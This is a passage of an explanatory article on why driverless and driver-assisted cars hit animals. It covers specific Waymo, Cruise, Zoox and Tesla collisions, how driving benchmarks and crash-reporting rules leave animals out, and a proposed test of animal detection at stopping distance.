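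A longer memory would have saved KitKat only if the software had detected the cat. The detector failed if it never reported the cat during the seconds the animal sat in front of the car, and the tracker failed if it dropped the cat after detection. The software may also have kept track of the cat while the planner wrongly treated the way as clear. Waymo reviewed the car's own footage but did not release it.

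The woman's crouching was another clue that there might be a problem, but the car probably couldn't recognise it as one, Matthew Wansley, a law professor at the Cardozo School of Law who specialises in automotive technology, told The New York Times. According to Barna, the car pulled away once she was out of its path. The software apparently treated her as a person to avoid hitting, not as evidence of something under the car. She also had no quick way to report the problem, because the only official option for a bystander was to scan a QR code and find the contact details on a web page.

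#### Earlier cases under the car

The blind area had already led to a person's injury. In 2023, another car threw a pedestrian under a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco, and the robotaxi dragged her 20 feet (about 6 metres). William Riggs told Popular Science that nobody had thought to put a camera under the vehicle. The accident made developers aware of the gap two years before KitKat's death.

A Zoox test car had a less serious accident in San Francisco in July 2025. A ball rolled out between parked cars, followed by a dog. The car braked, but its underside hit the dog. According to Zoox's account in NHTSA's *Report 30610-11514* (2025), the operator took over, stopped and reversed to free the animal. The dog's owner later reported scrapes and a possible cracked rib. The detector had evidently found the ball, the dog or both, but the dog was freed by a person who knew it was under the car.

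### Animals already in the lane

On 30 November 2025, about five weeks after KitKat's death, another driverless Waymo hit a small dog at Scott and Eddy streets in San Francisco. Waymo confirmed to Mission Local that the animal was unleashed, and Barna told The New York Times that the dog had died.

Companies usually describe how an animal ran out or emerged from behind something. In NHTSA's *Report 30270-13270* (2025), however, Waymo wrote only that the front right side of its car hit a domestic animal in the car's lane at 32 km/h. KTVU's *Waymo hits a dog in San Francisco* quotes a passenger's Reddit post saying that the dog "was rolling around in the street". Dagens PS's *Koppla husdjuren*, a Swedish overview, instead reports Waymo's explanation that this dog and KitKat appeared suddenly and from difficult angles.

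If the passenger is right, the car had the 10 metres or so it needed to stop. At that distance, even a cat is about 50 pixels tall in the earlier camera example and returns about 300 lidar pulses, so a weak signal would be a poor explanation. The detector may have missed the dog because a dog on its back has an unusual outline and lies close to the road. But the passenger may have seen the dog only at the last moment, and nobody has published a view from the front of the car.

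A less famous collision is harder to attribute to an animal's sudden movement. One night in December 2024, a driverless Waymo travelling at 48 km/h in Phoenix hit a dog lying motionless in its lane, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-9569* (2025). The detector may have missed the dog, or the lidar software may have removed it along with the road surface, because a dog lying down can be only about 20 centimetres high. The planner may also have treated it as debris that the car could drive over. Waymo's description doesn't establish whether the dog was already dead, and it doesn't mention any braking.

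The main driver-assistance case, the Tesla that drove through a deer, also involved an animal already in the road. The owner of the Model 3 shared the dashcam video in 2024 and said Full Self-Driving was on. According to Popular Science, the car neither braked nor steered away. Besides the weak signal and lack of training discussed earlier, Riggs suggested that the software may have lacked a precise estimate of the deer's distance or speed. The video can't show which of these was the cause. No driver-assistance collision with livestock seems to be documented even this well.

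### Animals that ran into the road

Most of the crash reports describe animals that entered the road shortly before impact. In NHTSA's *Report 30270-11840* (2025), Waymo describes a cat that came out from behind a parked vehicle as one of its cars drove along a narrow street in Austin in September 2025. No sensor on the car can detect an animal that is completely hidden behind a vehicle. If the cat ran at 5 metres per second and had to cover 1 metre to reach the car's path, it was in view for 0.2 seconds. At 42 km/h, the car travelled 2.3 metres in that time, and the car couldn't have stopped even at half that speed.

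Other reports describe the vehicle responding to the animal. In the same month, a dog ran into an Austin intersection in front of a Tesla robotaxi with a safety monitor on board. Tesla wrote in NHTSA's *Report 13781-11787* (2026) that the car slowed and steered left, but the dog kept running and hit the bottom of the front bumper. The collision happened in the early afternoon, so it is evidence that Tesla's cameras can detect a dog in daylight, but not that they can detect a grey kitten at night.

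In similar cases in 2026, Waymo reported slowing for a raccoon on a Texas highway in NHTSA's *Report 30270-13663* (2026), for a domestic animal in Los Angeles in NHTSA's *Report 30270-15002* (2026), and for a dog that came out between parked cars in San Francisco in NHTSA's *Report 30270-15403* (2026). It did not mention slowing in NHTSA's *Report 30270-15249* (2026), about a deer that ran in front of a driverless car carrying a passenger at 1 a.m. in Burlingame, California.

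The table gives the distance each car needed to stop, under the same assumptions as before.

| Collision | Reported speed | Stopping distance | Response the company described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, Austin, September 2025 | 42 km/h | 15 m | None |
| Dog, Austin, September 2025 (Tesla) | 43 km/h | 16 m | Slowed, steered left |
| Raccoon, Texas highway, January 2026 | 79 km/h | 45 m | Slowed |
| Deer, Burlingame, May 2026 | 77 km/h | 44 m | None |
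| Domestic animal, Los Angeles, May 2026 | 45 km/h | 17 m | Slowed |
| Dog, San Francisco, June 2026 | 26 km/h | 7 m | Slowed, moved left |

When a car slows for an animal, its sensors and detector have found something. That rules out a complete miss, but not a late detection, a wrong prediction or braking that was too gentle. The companies don't say how far away the animal was or how hard the car braked, and the single speed in each report isn't enough to calculate either.

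Several explanations could fit the Burlingame deer collision. If the deer ran at 8 metres per second from a hidden spot 3 metres outside the car's path, the car had 0.4 seconds to respond and could only have reduced the force of the collision slightly. If the deer had been standing in view on the verge, a car that recognised it could have slowed earlier. The car may also have braked without Waymo mentioning it in its description. The crash report lists the California Highway Patrol as the investigating agency, but there seem to be no published findings.

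Some collisions involved the side of the car rather than the front. In Phoenix in June 2024, an animal that looked like a cat ran towards a Waymo, and the rear of the driver's side hit it, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-8120* (2024). At 56 km/h, a car 4.7 metres long passes a given point in 0.3 seconds. An animal that runs into the side or under a rear wheel may have been well clear of the car's path when the front went past, so such a collision is poor evidence that the system failed to detect the animal.

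One collision shows the danger of braking for an animal. In May 2025, a driverless Waymo in Paradise Valley, Arizona, braked for a cat, touched it and stopped. The cat ran away. An SUV then hit the Waymo from behind, and another car hit the SUV and a third vehicle. Nobody reported an injury, but at least one airbag deployed and a vehicle needed towing, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-10695* (2025). Waymo's planner evidently doesn't always ignore cats. The crash gives some support to designers who worry about stopping suddenly for small animals in traffic.

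### Could a human driver have avoided the animals?

Waymo called the 2023 collision unavoidable, according to Popular Science. The company can test such claims against a model of a fully attentive human driver. It did so after one of its cars hit a child who ran out from behind a tall SUV near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* reports that Waymo said its car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that its peer-reviewed model estimated a human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

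If both braked at 7 metres per second squared, the difference between 6 and 14 mph would mean the human started braking about 0.3 seconds later. To check the figure, outsiders would need to know when the child came into view, when the car began to brake and how hard it braked. Waymo's public statements about the animals include neither these measurements nor a comparable result from the model.

In the 2023 collision, the person in the driver's seat didn't see the dog. This is weak evidence that a human driver would also have missed it, because it comes from one person who was supervising a car that was steering itself, and someone who is driving may or may not pay more attention. According to Futurism, a passenger in the November 2025 collision wrote that a human might not have avoided the dog either, but would have reacted differently to a bump and a car full of screaming people.

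Reaction time hardly matters in KitKat's case, because the car was standing still. Meg Brigman, the woman in the video, believes a driver would have seen her kneeling and asked what was wrong. She could also have told the driver about the cat. But a driver sitting on the left can't see a cat at the front right tyre, and might have driven off as soon as she stepped back. A human would probably have had a better chance than the software of avoiding the cat, because Brigman could have alerted them rather than because of better eyesight.

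Human drivers kill many pets. San Francisco doesn't count these deaths, but its animal-control agency estimated that cars kill hundreds of animals each year, according to a news story in the AI Incident Database. Shortly after KitKat's death, the agency had the bodies of 12 cats that cars had probably hit within a few weeks. These numbers make it plausible that a human driver could have hit KitKat too, but they don't establish what an attentive driver would have done.

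A Reddit user quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Hits a Dog In San Francisco, Reigniting Safety Debate* (2025) rejected the comparison with human drivers, arguing that robotaxis should meet a higher standard because their purpose is to make fewer mistakes than people do. By that standard, a collision on a dark street that a human driver couldn't have avoided could still count as a failure for a car with lidar.

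### Animal strikes per mile

No published study seems to compare how often automated and human-driven cars hit animals per mile. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes per mile for Waymo in four cities, but it counts only crashes that a person would typically report to the police, which probably excludes most collisions with pets. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, NHTSA, 2026) sorts 1,437 crashes of light vehicles with automated driving systems between July 2021 and June 2025. In 21 of them, the vehicle drove forward into a pedestrian or an animal, but the paper doesn't separate the two.

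The No Kill Advocacy Center's *Waymo hits a dog* counts at least 14 animal collisions by Waymo's cars between mid-2021 and the end of 2025, five of them fatal to the animal. Fortune (2026) puts Waymo's automated driving at more than 127 million miles. That is roughly one collision per 9 million miles, but this rate could be misleading, partly because the two figures may not cover the same period.

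Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year. Based on the 337,647 animal crashes that police recorded in 2023, human drivers hit about one animal per 9 million miles, which is close to Waymo's rate. Based on State Farm's estimate of 1.6 million insurance claims, they hit one per 2 million miles, more than four times Waymo's rate. Neither comparison is fair, because most of the human crashes involve deer, and few deer live where Waymo operates. Waymo's reports also include animals that ran away after a light touch, which human drivers would hardly ever report. Some of Waymo's collisions may also be counted twice, since its contractor Transdev reported the 2023 dog collision a second time, in NHTSA's *Report 30531-5770* (2023).

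The numbers are too small to rank companies. Tesla's robotaxis had driven roughly 500,000 miles by November 2025 and had one reported animal strike, the dog in Austin. If strikes happen independently, the 95% confidence interval for Tesla's true rate runs from one strike per 20 million miles to one per 90,000. Waymo's rate of one per 9 million lies within that range. The comparison therefore doesn't support Musk's charge, reported by Price, that Waymo's cars are "pet destroyers", or the opposite claim about Tesla.

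The collisions don't show which sensors work better either. Waymo's cars have lidar and radar and Tesla's don't, but the two fleets also differ in their software, cities, hours and use of human monitors. Suppose one fleet hit an animal every 9 million miles and another, on the same streets at the same hours, hit animals half as often. Each fleet would have to drive over 400 million miles to have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant difference at the usual level.

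## Why benchmarks, vehicle tests and crash reports rarely measure animal detection

Collisions are too rare to show quickly how well a driving system detects animals. Benchmarks and track tests can measure this sooner, as they do for pedestrians, but most leave animals out of the score, even when the data includes them.

### What driving datasets label and score

The creators of a driving dataset decide which objects to label and which of those labels count towards a detector's score. The nuScenes dataset labels animals but leaves them out of the score. *NuScenes Dataset*, a data card, lists 787 boxes around animals and 208,240 around adult pedestrians, out of 1,166,187 in total. *nuScenes*, the paper that introduced the dataset, reports that similar classes were merged and those with fewer than 10,000 annotations removed, which reduced 23 classes to 10. Animals became "void", so finding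 them doesn't improve a detector's score. If the detector labels a dog as a pedestrian, the box counts as a false detection.

Rarity can't be the only reason animals are void. Children have 2,066 boxes and police officers only 727, but both count as pedestrians. There was no larger class to put animals in. Carts, bins and other things that people push or pull are also void, even though they have 24,605 boxes, well above the threshold.

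Argoverse 2, recorded in six American cities, is the main exception. Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Argoverse 2* that annotators labeled 30 classes, and that the 26 with at least 6,000 boxes count towards the score. One of these is "dog", which Argoverse's *3D Object Detection* defines as any member of the canine family. The full label list, reproduced in py123d's *Argoverse 2*, also includes "animal", but that is one of the four classes that don't count, so a detector can get a perfect score without finding a deer or a cat.

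Wilson and colleagues also published a dataset for predicting how road users will move. They say that pets matter for this task, but the dataset's five types of moving road user are vehicles, buses, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

The table shows how the best-known datasets treat animals.

| Dataset | Animal labels | Animals in the main scored task |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | None | None; three classes count |
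| Cityscapes | Only in a catch-all class for movable things | None; 19 classes count |
| nuScenes | One class, 787 boxes | None; 10 classes count |
| Waymo Open | Ground animals and birds, in camera images only | None; vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists count |
| Argoverse 2 | Dogs, and a second class for other animals | Dogs, one of 26 classes |
| CODA | Dogs and other animals | Yes, but pooled with cones, barriers and other objects |
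| COOOL | About 40,000 boxes | Yes, but pooled with other hazards, and entrants receive the boxes |

The Waymo Open dataset labels animals, but its main task doesn't use those labels. Waymo's annotators assigned every pixel in 100,000 camera images to one of 28 categories, including "ground animal" and "bird". The main task is 3D detection, which is closer to what a planner needs. *What Matters in Range View 3D Object Detection* (2024) describes that task as covering only vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, up to about 80 metres away.

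A class that is scored in one dataset can still be missing from a new test built from that dataset. *3D-MOOD* (2025) used Argoverse 2 to test whether detectors find classes they weren't trained on, which is the kind of test animals need. Its test set included 23 of the 26 classes and lacked wheelchairs, message-board trailers and dogs.

Newer datasets haven't closed the gap. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) lists 11 driving datasets published since 2022, eight of which have no benchmarks. Animals may well appear in some of these recordings, but without a benchmark, researchers have no common score to compare. *SearchAD* (2026) takes a more useful approach to rare objects by reporting a separate score for each rare class, such as skateboards or strollers. However, it scores how well software finds stored images of these objects, not how well it detects them from a moving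 car.

### How much animals can change a score

Even if animals counted, the usual totals would barely register them. Suppose that a detector finds every other object in nuScenes but misses all the animals. Its recall over all boxes is

(1,166,187 − 787) / 1,166,187 = 99.93%

so missing every animal costs 0.07 percentage points. Finding one more car in a hundred would add 4,933 boxes, more than six times as many as all the animals together. An engineer who wants a higher total has every reason to work on cars.

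Mean average precision treats animals very differently, because each class has the same weight however few objects it contains. If a detector averages 0.70 over ten classes and its creators add an eleventh in which it scores zero, the mean becomes

(10 × 0.70 + 0) / 11 = 0.64

A drop of 0.06 would be hard to overlook on a leaderboard, so removing the animal class makes detectors look noticeably better, whatever the reason for removing it.

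The more classes a benchmark has, the less a low score on one of them reduces the mean. In December 2022, the best result that Wilson and colleagues list for Argoverse 2 was a mean average precision of 0.46. A detector that scored 0.48 on each of the other 25 classes and zero on dogs would have the same mean. Readers therefore need the score for each class, which some papers provide. *Voxel Densification for Serialized 3D Object Detection* (2025), for example, has a separate column for dogs in its results. Wilson and colleagues found that their own baseline detector did poorly on dogs, strollers and wheelchairs "despite significant amounts of training data".

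KITTI lists results separately by class and difficulty, with no overall figure. Fong and colleagues, some of whom helped create nuScenes, say that most papers therefore compare only the result for cars of medium difficulty and neglect rare classes. They say they chose a single leaderboard for nuScenes to avoid this. But its main score is an average over ten classes, so it doesn't measure detection of any other class, such as animals.

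In *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection*, Peri, Dave and colleagues (2022) argue that scoring detectors only on common classes is flawed. They retrained several detectors on 18 nuScenes classes instead of the usual ten. One of the strongest, which used only lidar, had a mean average precision of 76.4% on classes with over 50,000 boxes and 3.5% on classes with fewer than 5,000. Animals, with 787 boxes, would belong to the second group, but even the 18 classes seem to exclude them, because the broader categories that Peri and colleagues used for training were vehicles, pedestrians and movable objects such as barriers.

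The same type of detector scored much higher on the rare classes of Argoverse 2, at 30.2%. *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Fusion* (2023) attributes the difference to Argoverse 2 having more examples per class. This supports the view that too little training data is a large part of the problem. It also means the low nuScenes score probably exaggerates how hard rare objects are to detect in principle.

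### A few animals, filmed many times

There was a sound statistical reason to exclude small classes from the nuScenes benchmark. Annotators labeled each object twice a second in 20-second scenes, so one dog that stays in view for a whole scene produces 40 boxes. The 787 animal boxes could show as few as 20 animals, or about 79 if a typical animal stays in view for five seconds.

Because misses come in runs, boxes around the same animal are not independent tests. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

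effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of boxes, m is the number of boxes per animal, and r measures how similar the results are for boxes of the same animal, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

nuScenes sets aside 150 of its 1,000 scenes for validation. If animals are spread evenly, about 118 boxes fall there, showing perhaps 12 animals. With 10 boxes per animal and r = 0.8, the effective sample is only 14. Suppose that a detector finds 60% of the boxes. Treated as independent, the 118 boxes would give a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 69%. With an effective sample of 14, the interval runs from about 35% to 85%. Two detectors could swap places on a leaderboard because of a single dog.

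Argoverse 2 reduces this problem less than it appears to, because labeling the same scenes more often increases the number of boxes without adding animals. It labels objects ten times a second, so a dog that stays in view for a full 15-second scene produces 150 boxes, and 40 such dogs would be enough to meet the 6,000-box minimum. The whole dataset covers 4.2 hours of driving, according to Argoverse's *Sensor Dataset*.

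The nuScenes team took a better approach in nuImages, a later collection of 93,000 labeled images. They used nearly 500 recorded drives instead of 83, which should capture more individual animals for the same labeling effort. They chose about three quarters of the images because they were difficult for a detector, with special attention to rare classes, bad weather and night.

### Animals that never enter the count

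Some labeling rules remove the hardest cases before any detector runs. Fong and colleagues explain that nuScenes discards every box that contains no lidar or radar points, because the object is probably hidden or too far away. That would be true for a car, but a cat in plain view can fall between two rows of lidar pulses. If radar misses the cat too, its box is discarded, and the benchmark doesn't count a detector's failure to find it.

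The animals that remain have few lidar points. The data card lists 5,385 in total, or about seven per box, compared with ten for an adult pedestrian and 77 for a car. These averages include distant objects, but seven points is roughly what a cat returned at 69 metres in the earlier calculation. If sensors receive too little signal from animals, a benchmark that drops boxes without lidar points will understate the problem.

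In Argoverse 2, annotators labeled objects only within five metres of the mapped drivable area. This limit is reasonable for traffic, but it excludes a deer standing eight metres from the road, which a driver would slow down for if they noticed it.

A detector's score can also depend heavily on where the objects are. One lidar detector in the nuScenes paper had an average precision of 1% for bicycles. When the researchers counted only bicycles on roads and pavements, the figure rose to 30%, probably because many of the others were parked and partly hidden. A single score for animals would have the same weakness, since it would combine results for dogs in the lane with results for dogs behind fences.

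Average scores also hide how much detection scores drop at night. On the night scenes in nuScenes, mean average precision was 36% lower in relative terms than on the full validation set for a lidar detector, and 55% and 58% lower for two camera detectors. These figures cover only the ten scored classes. The larger drops for the camera detectors are consistent with cameras depending more on light than lidar does. However, the night scenes contain few objects and were harder to label, so part of the drop may have come from the data.

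The nuScenes tracking task includes two measures that would suit animals well: the time between an object's first appearance and its first detection, and the longest gap during which the tracker loses it. A planner needs both to be short. But the tracking task, too, excludes animals from scoring, so nobody has to report either figure for them.

### What cars must brake for in tests

Track tests measure the whole car, including the brakes. The main programmes for automatic emergency braking test cars against other road users:

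| Programme | Targets in braking tests |
|---|---|
| US federal standard No. 127 (2024) | Car, adult and child pedestrians |
| UN Regulation No. 152 | Car, pedestrian and, in later versions, cyclist |
| Euro NCAP, a European rating programme | Car, motorcycle, cyclist, adult and child pedestrians |
| IIHS, the American insurers' institute | Car, motorcycle, truck trailer, adult and child pedestrians |

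None of these appears to include an animal. The US standard tests for needless braking, using a steel plate lying on the road and a gap between two parked cars. A car that does not respond to any animal can pass both parts of that standard.

Researchers who plan tests systematically sometimes leave animals out as well. In *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems*, Hsu sorts the situations that precede crashes into nine groups, one of which is animals, and also lists animals among the objects a car may meet on the road. Hsu argues that a network has almost no chance of detecting something absent from its training data, so developers should check how many training images they have for each kind of object and situation. For the track test, however, Hsu chose pedestrians, and eleven cars approached a dummy at 40 km/h as it crossed from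 either side, stood still or walked away.

Some cars responded inconsistently to the same pedestrian dummy, depending on the light and on whether it was crossing. At night, results with high beams resembled those in daylight, but results without them varied considerably. If cars are this inconsistent with pedestrians, a few successful runs with a dummy deer would prove little. A car that brakes in five runs out of five could still have a true success rate as low as 55%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To establish a rate of at least 95% at the same confidence level, testers would need 59 runs without a failure.

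Sweden has two well-known kinds of moose testing, and neither measures detection. The "moose test" checks whether a car stays stable when its driver swerves around cones. In 2001, the engineer Magnus Gens built a moose dummy from rubber plates, designed to damage a car as a real moose would. A dummy for braking tests has to resemble an animal to a camera, a radar and a lidar, and survive repeated hits.

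Without a test, buyers have to rely on the owner's manual. Volvo's is unusually specific, excluding dogs, cats and running animals from what its system can detect. But a warning that a system may not detect an animal could apply to a system that misses one in ten animals or nine in ten. Carmakers have a legal interest in defining broadly what drivers can't rely on, and they don't publish the measurements behind their warnings.

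### Which animal strikes companies must report

The federal crash reports come from NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in 2021. As amended in June 2025, the order sets different reporting thresholds for driver assistance and automated driving. For either type of system, a crash is reportable only if the system was in use within 30 seconds of it.

For level 2 systems such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving in private cars, companies must report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or the car hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, a category that covers only people. If a Tesla using the system kills a deer but no one goes to hospital and no airbag deploys, the company doesn't have to report it. This gap is large because private cars with driver assistance travel far more on country roads than robotaxis do.

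A crash involving an automated driving system must be reported if it causes more than about $1,000 in property damage. US law generally treats pets as property, but a wild animal has no owner, so when a car hits a raccoon, only the damage to the car counts. Waymo reported the death of KitKat, a cat, although the car hit him at walking pace. The company may have valued the loss above the threshold, or it may have chosen to report the death anyway. Another company might not report a similar death, so counts are hard to compare even between robotaxi fleets.

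NHTSA's public crash data contain one row per report. The report form has fields for the place, time, weather, lighting, road type and speed, and "animal" is one of the options for what the car hit. The form has no field for the animal's species or size, the distance at which the system first detected it, or the moment the car began to brake. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep their description of the crash confidential.

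Three extra fields in these reports would help an investigator distinguish between a hidden animal, a missed detection and a late response: the distance at which the animal came into view, the distance at which the software first detected it, and the time at which braking began. The NTSB obtained this kind of detail for the Uber crash from the car's records. Companies might object that the figures would reveal how their software works, but NHTSA could publish them in broad ranges.

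Better crash reports would still cover only failures. To calculate how often a system succeeds, researchers also need to know how many animals the cars avoided. Suppose a fleet reports 14 animal strikes. If its cars met 1,000 animals in their path, they avoided 98.6% of them, but if they met 20, they avoided only 30%. Companies can search their recordings for encounters that ended without a strike, but the crash-reporting order doesn't require them to.

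### Should people come first?

Testing organisations have good reasons to leave animals until later. In 2023, American drivers killed more than 7,300 pedestrians, while 234 people died in crashes that began with an animal. An organisation with time to add one more test would probably save more lives by adding another pedestrian scenario, such as a person in dark clothing. Pedestrian dummies also took years to standardise, even though people vary far less than animals do. A test with a realistic deer dummy would not show whether a car brakes for a cat.

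A poorly designed test could do harm. If carmakers earned points for stopping for a dummy dog, they might lower their detection thresholds until cars braked for bags and shadows, which would put the drivers behind them at risk of a rear-end collision.

These arguments justify giving animals a small share of testing, but not leaving them out almost entirely. Police-reported crashes involving animals injured people in 40,950 cases in 2023, so a test with a large animal would also protect people. The rarity of these encounters is a reason to run track tests, because a track can stage in an afternoon an encounter that a car might have once in years. Existing test programmes show how to limit false alarms, and an animal test could include a plastic bag for the same purpose.

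Cost is a weaker explanation for the lack of animal results in benchmarks than in track tests, because annotators have already drawn boxes around animals in nuScenes and Argoverse 2. Publishing a separate animal score with its wide confidence interval would take little extra work and would not change the main ranking.

A dog on a lead is partly protected when the car detects its owner, but the dogs in the collision reports were mostly loose, and deer don't have owners. This answers the subtler objection that animals in cities are usually near a person whom the car will detect anyway. Peri and colleagues answer the same argument about strollers, which are usually next to an adult, by pointing out that a stroller can be unattended.

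### A test that researchers could run now

A useful animal test would measure whether the system detects an animal while the car can still stop. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2022) used a similar test for pedestrians in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*. They calculated a braking distance of 22 metres, including safety margins, at 30 km/h on a slippery road. A pedestrian at that distance is about 190 pixels tall in their camera images. They separately reported misses among clearly visible pedestrians at least this tall, because missing someone directly in front of the car matters more than missing someone in a distant crowd.

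The usual pedestrian benchmark excludes anyone less than 50 pixels tall. In the same images, a dog half a metre tall would be about 56 pixels tall at 22 metres, but a cat would be only 28. The 50-pixel cutoff would therefore exclude the cat at the distance where the car has to brake. An animal test should set its limits by distance rather than image size.

Its main score could be

recall at stopping distance = animals reported by distance d / animals in view at distance d

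where d is the stopping distance at the speed being tested. The animal must also remain on the object list from then on, apart from gaps short enough for the tracker to bridge. Animals that are still hidden at distance d belong in a separate count, because no detector could have found them in time.

This score can differ sharply from ordinary recall. A detector that finds every deer within 40 metres and none beyond would find the deer in 40% of frames during an approach from 100 metres at constant speed. Its recall at the stopping distance would be 100% from 50 km/h and zero from 100 km/h. A carmaker could use the two stopping-distance figures, but not the 40%, to set a speed limit for roads with deer.

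The three groups in the table would cover most of the variation. The distances assume a half-second delay and hard braking on a dry road.

| Group | Examples | Speeds | Stopping distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Deer, moose, cow, horse | 50, 80 and 100 km/h | 21, 46 and 69 m |
| Medium | Dog, sheep, wild boar | 50 and 80 km/h | 21 and 46 m |
| Small | Cat, hare, hedgehog | 30 and 50 km/h | 9 and 21 m |

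Researchers would record each group in daylight, at dusk and on unlit roads at night, with animals that stand or lie still, walk, or run. For the night recordings, they should note whether the headlights were on low or high beam, a detail that Hsu found in none of eight pedestrian datasets. Three groups, three kinds of light and three kinds of movement make 27 combinations. With about 900 separate encounters, each combination would have about 33 and each single condition, such as night, would have about 300. A recall of 60% would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points for each condition and 17 for each combination. The test could therefore show whether darkness matters more than size, but it could not rank two similar detectors on a single combination, such as running cats at dusk.

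nuScenes contains far fewer than nine hundred encounters, but a fleet of a few thousand cars could probably collect that many. Researchers could add recordings from farms, wildlife parks and roads with frequent crossings. The test should use places that don't appear in the training data, because familiar backgrounds raised scores substantially in the experiments by Singh and colleagues.

Annotators should label each encounter backwards in time. A cat that is obvious at 10 metres is easy to trace through earlier frames to 21 metres, even if it is a faint smudge with no lidar points at that distance. Labelling this way would keep the difficult bounding boxes that nuScenes discards.

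An animal test could count a detection as correct if the system reports any class that makes the car brake and places the animal within about two metres of its real position. This would go further than the score proposed by Peri and colleagues, which doesn't penalise confusion between related classes, such as a child reported as an adult. Organisers could also report results for each species separately, for developers who want to predict how animals move.

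A test should measure false alarms as carefully as missed animals, because a detector that reports an animal everywhere has perfect recall. Entrants would run the same software, with the same thresholds, on thousands of kilometres of ordinary driving without animals near the road. The organisers would compare only systems that stay below an agreed limit, for example one needless emergency stop per 10,000 kilometres. Feifel and colleagues separate "ghost" detections, which have nothing relevant nearby, from boxes that are merely the wrong size. This distinction is also useful for animal detection, since a box that is too large for a deer does no harm if the car stops.

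A smaller track test would then check whether detection leads to braking. It could begin with two dummies, a deer and a medium-sized dog, each standing in the lane in some runs and crossing it in others. Testers would record the speed at impact as well as whether the car stopped, because slowing from 90 to 40 km/h removes about 80% of the energy even if the car still hits the deer. To limit the number of runs, they could test each car at the highest speed first and move to lower speeds only if it fails. Some runs should have a second car following closely, so that the test includes the risk of a rear-end collision when the first car stops suddenly.
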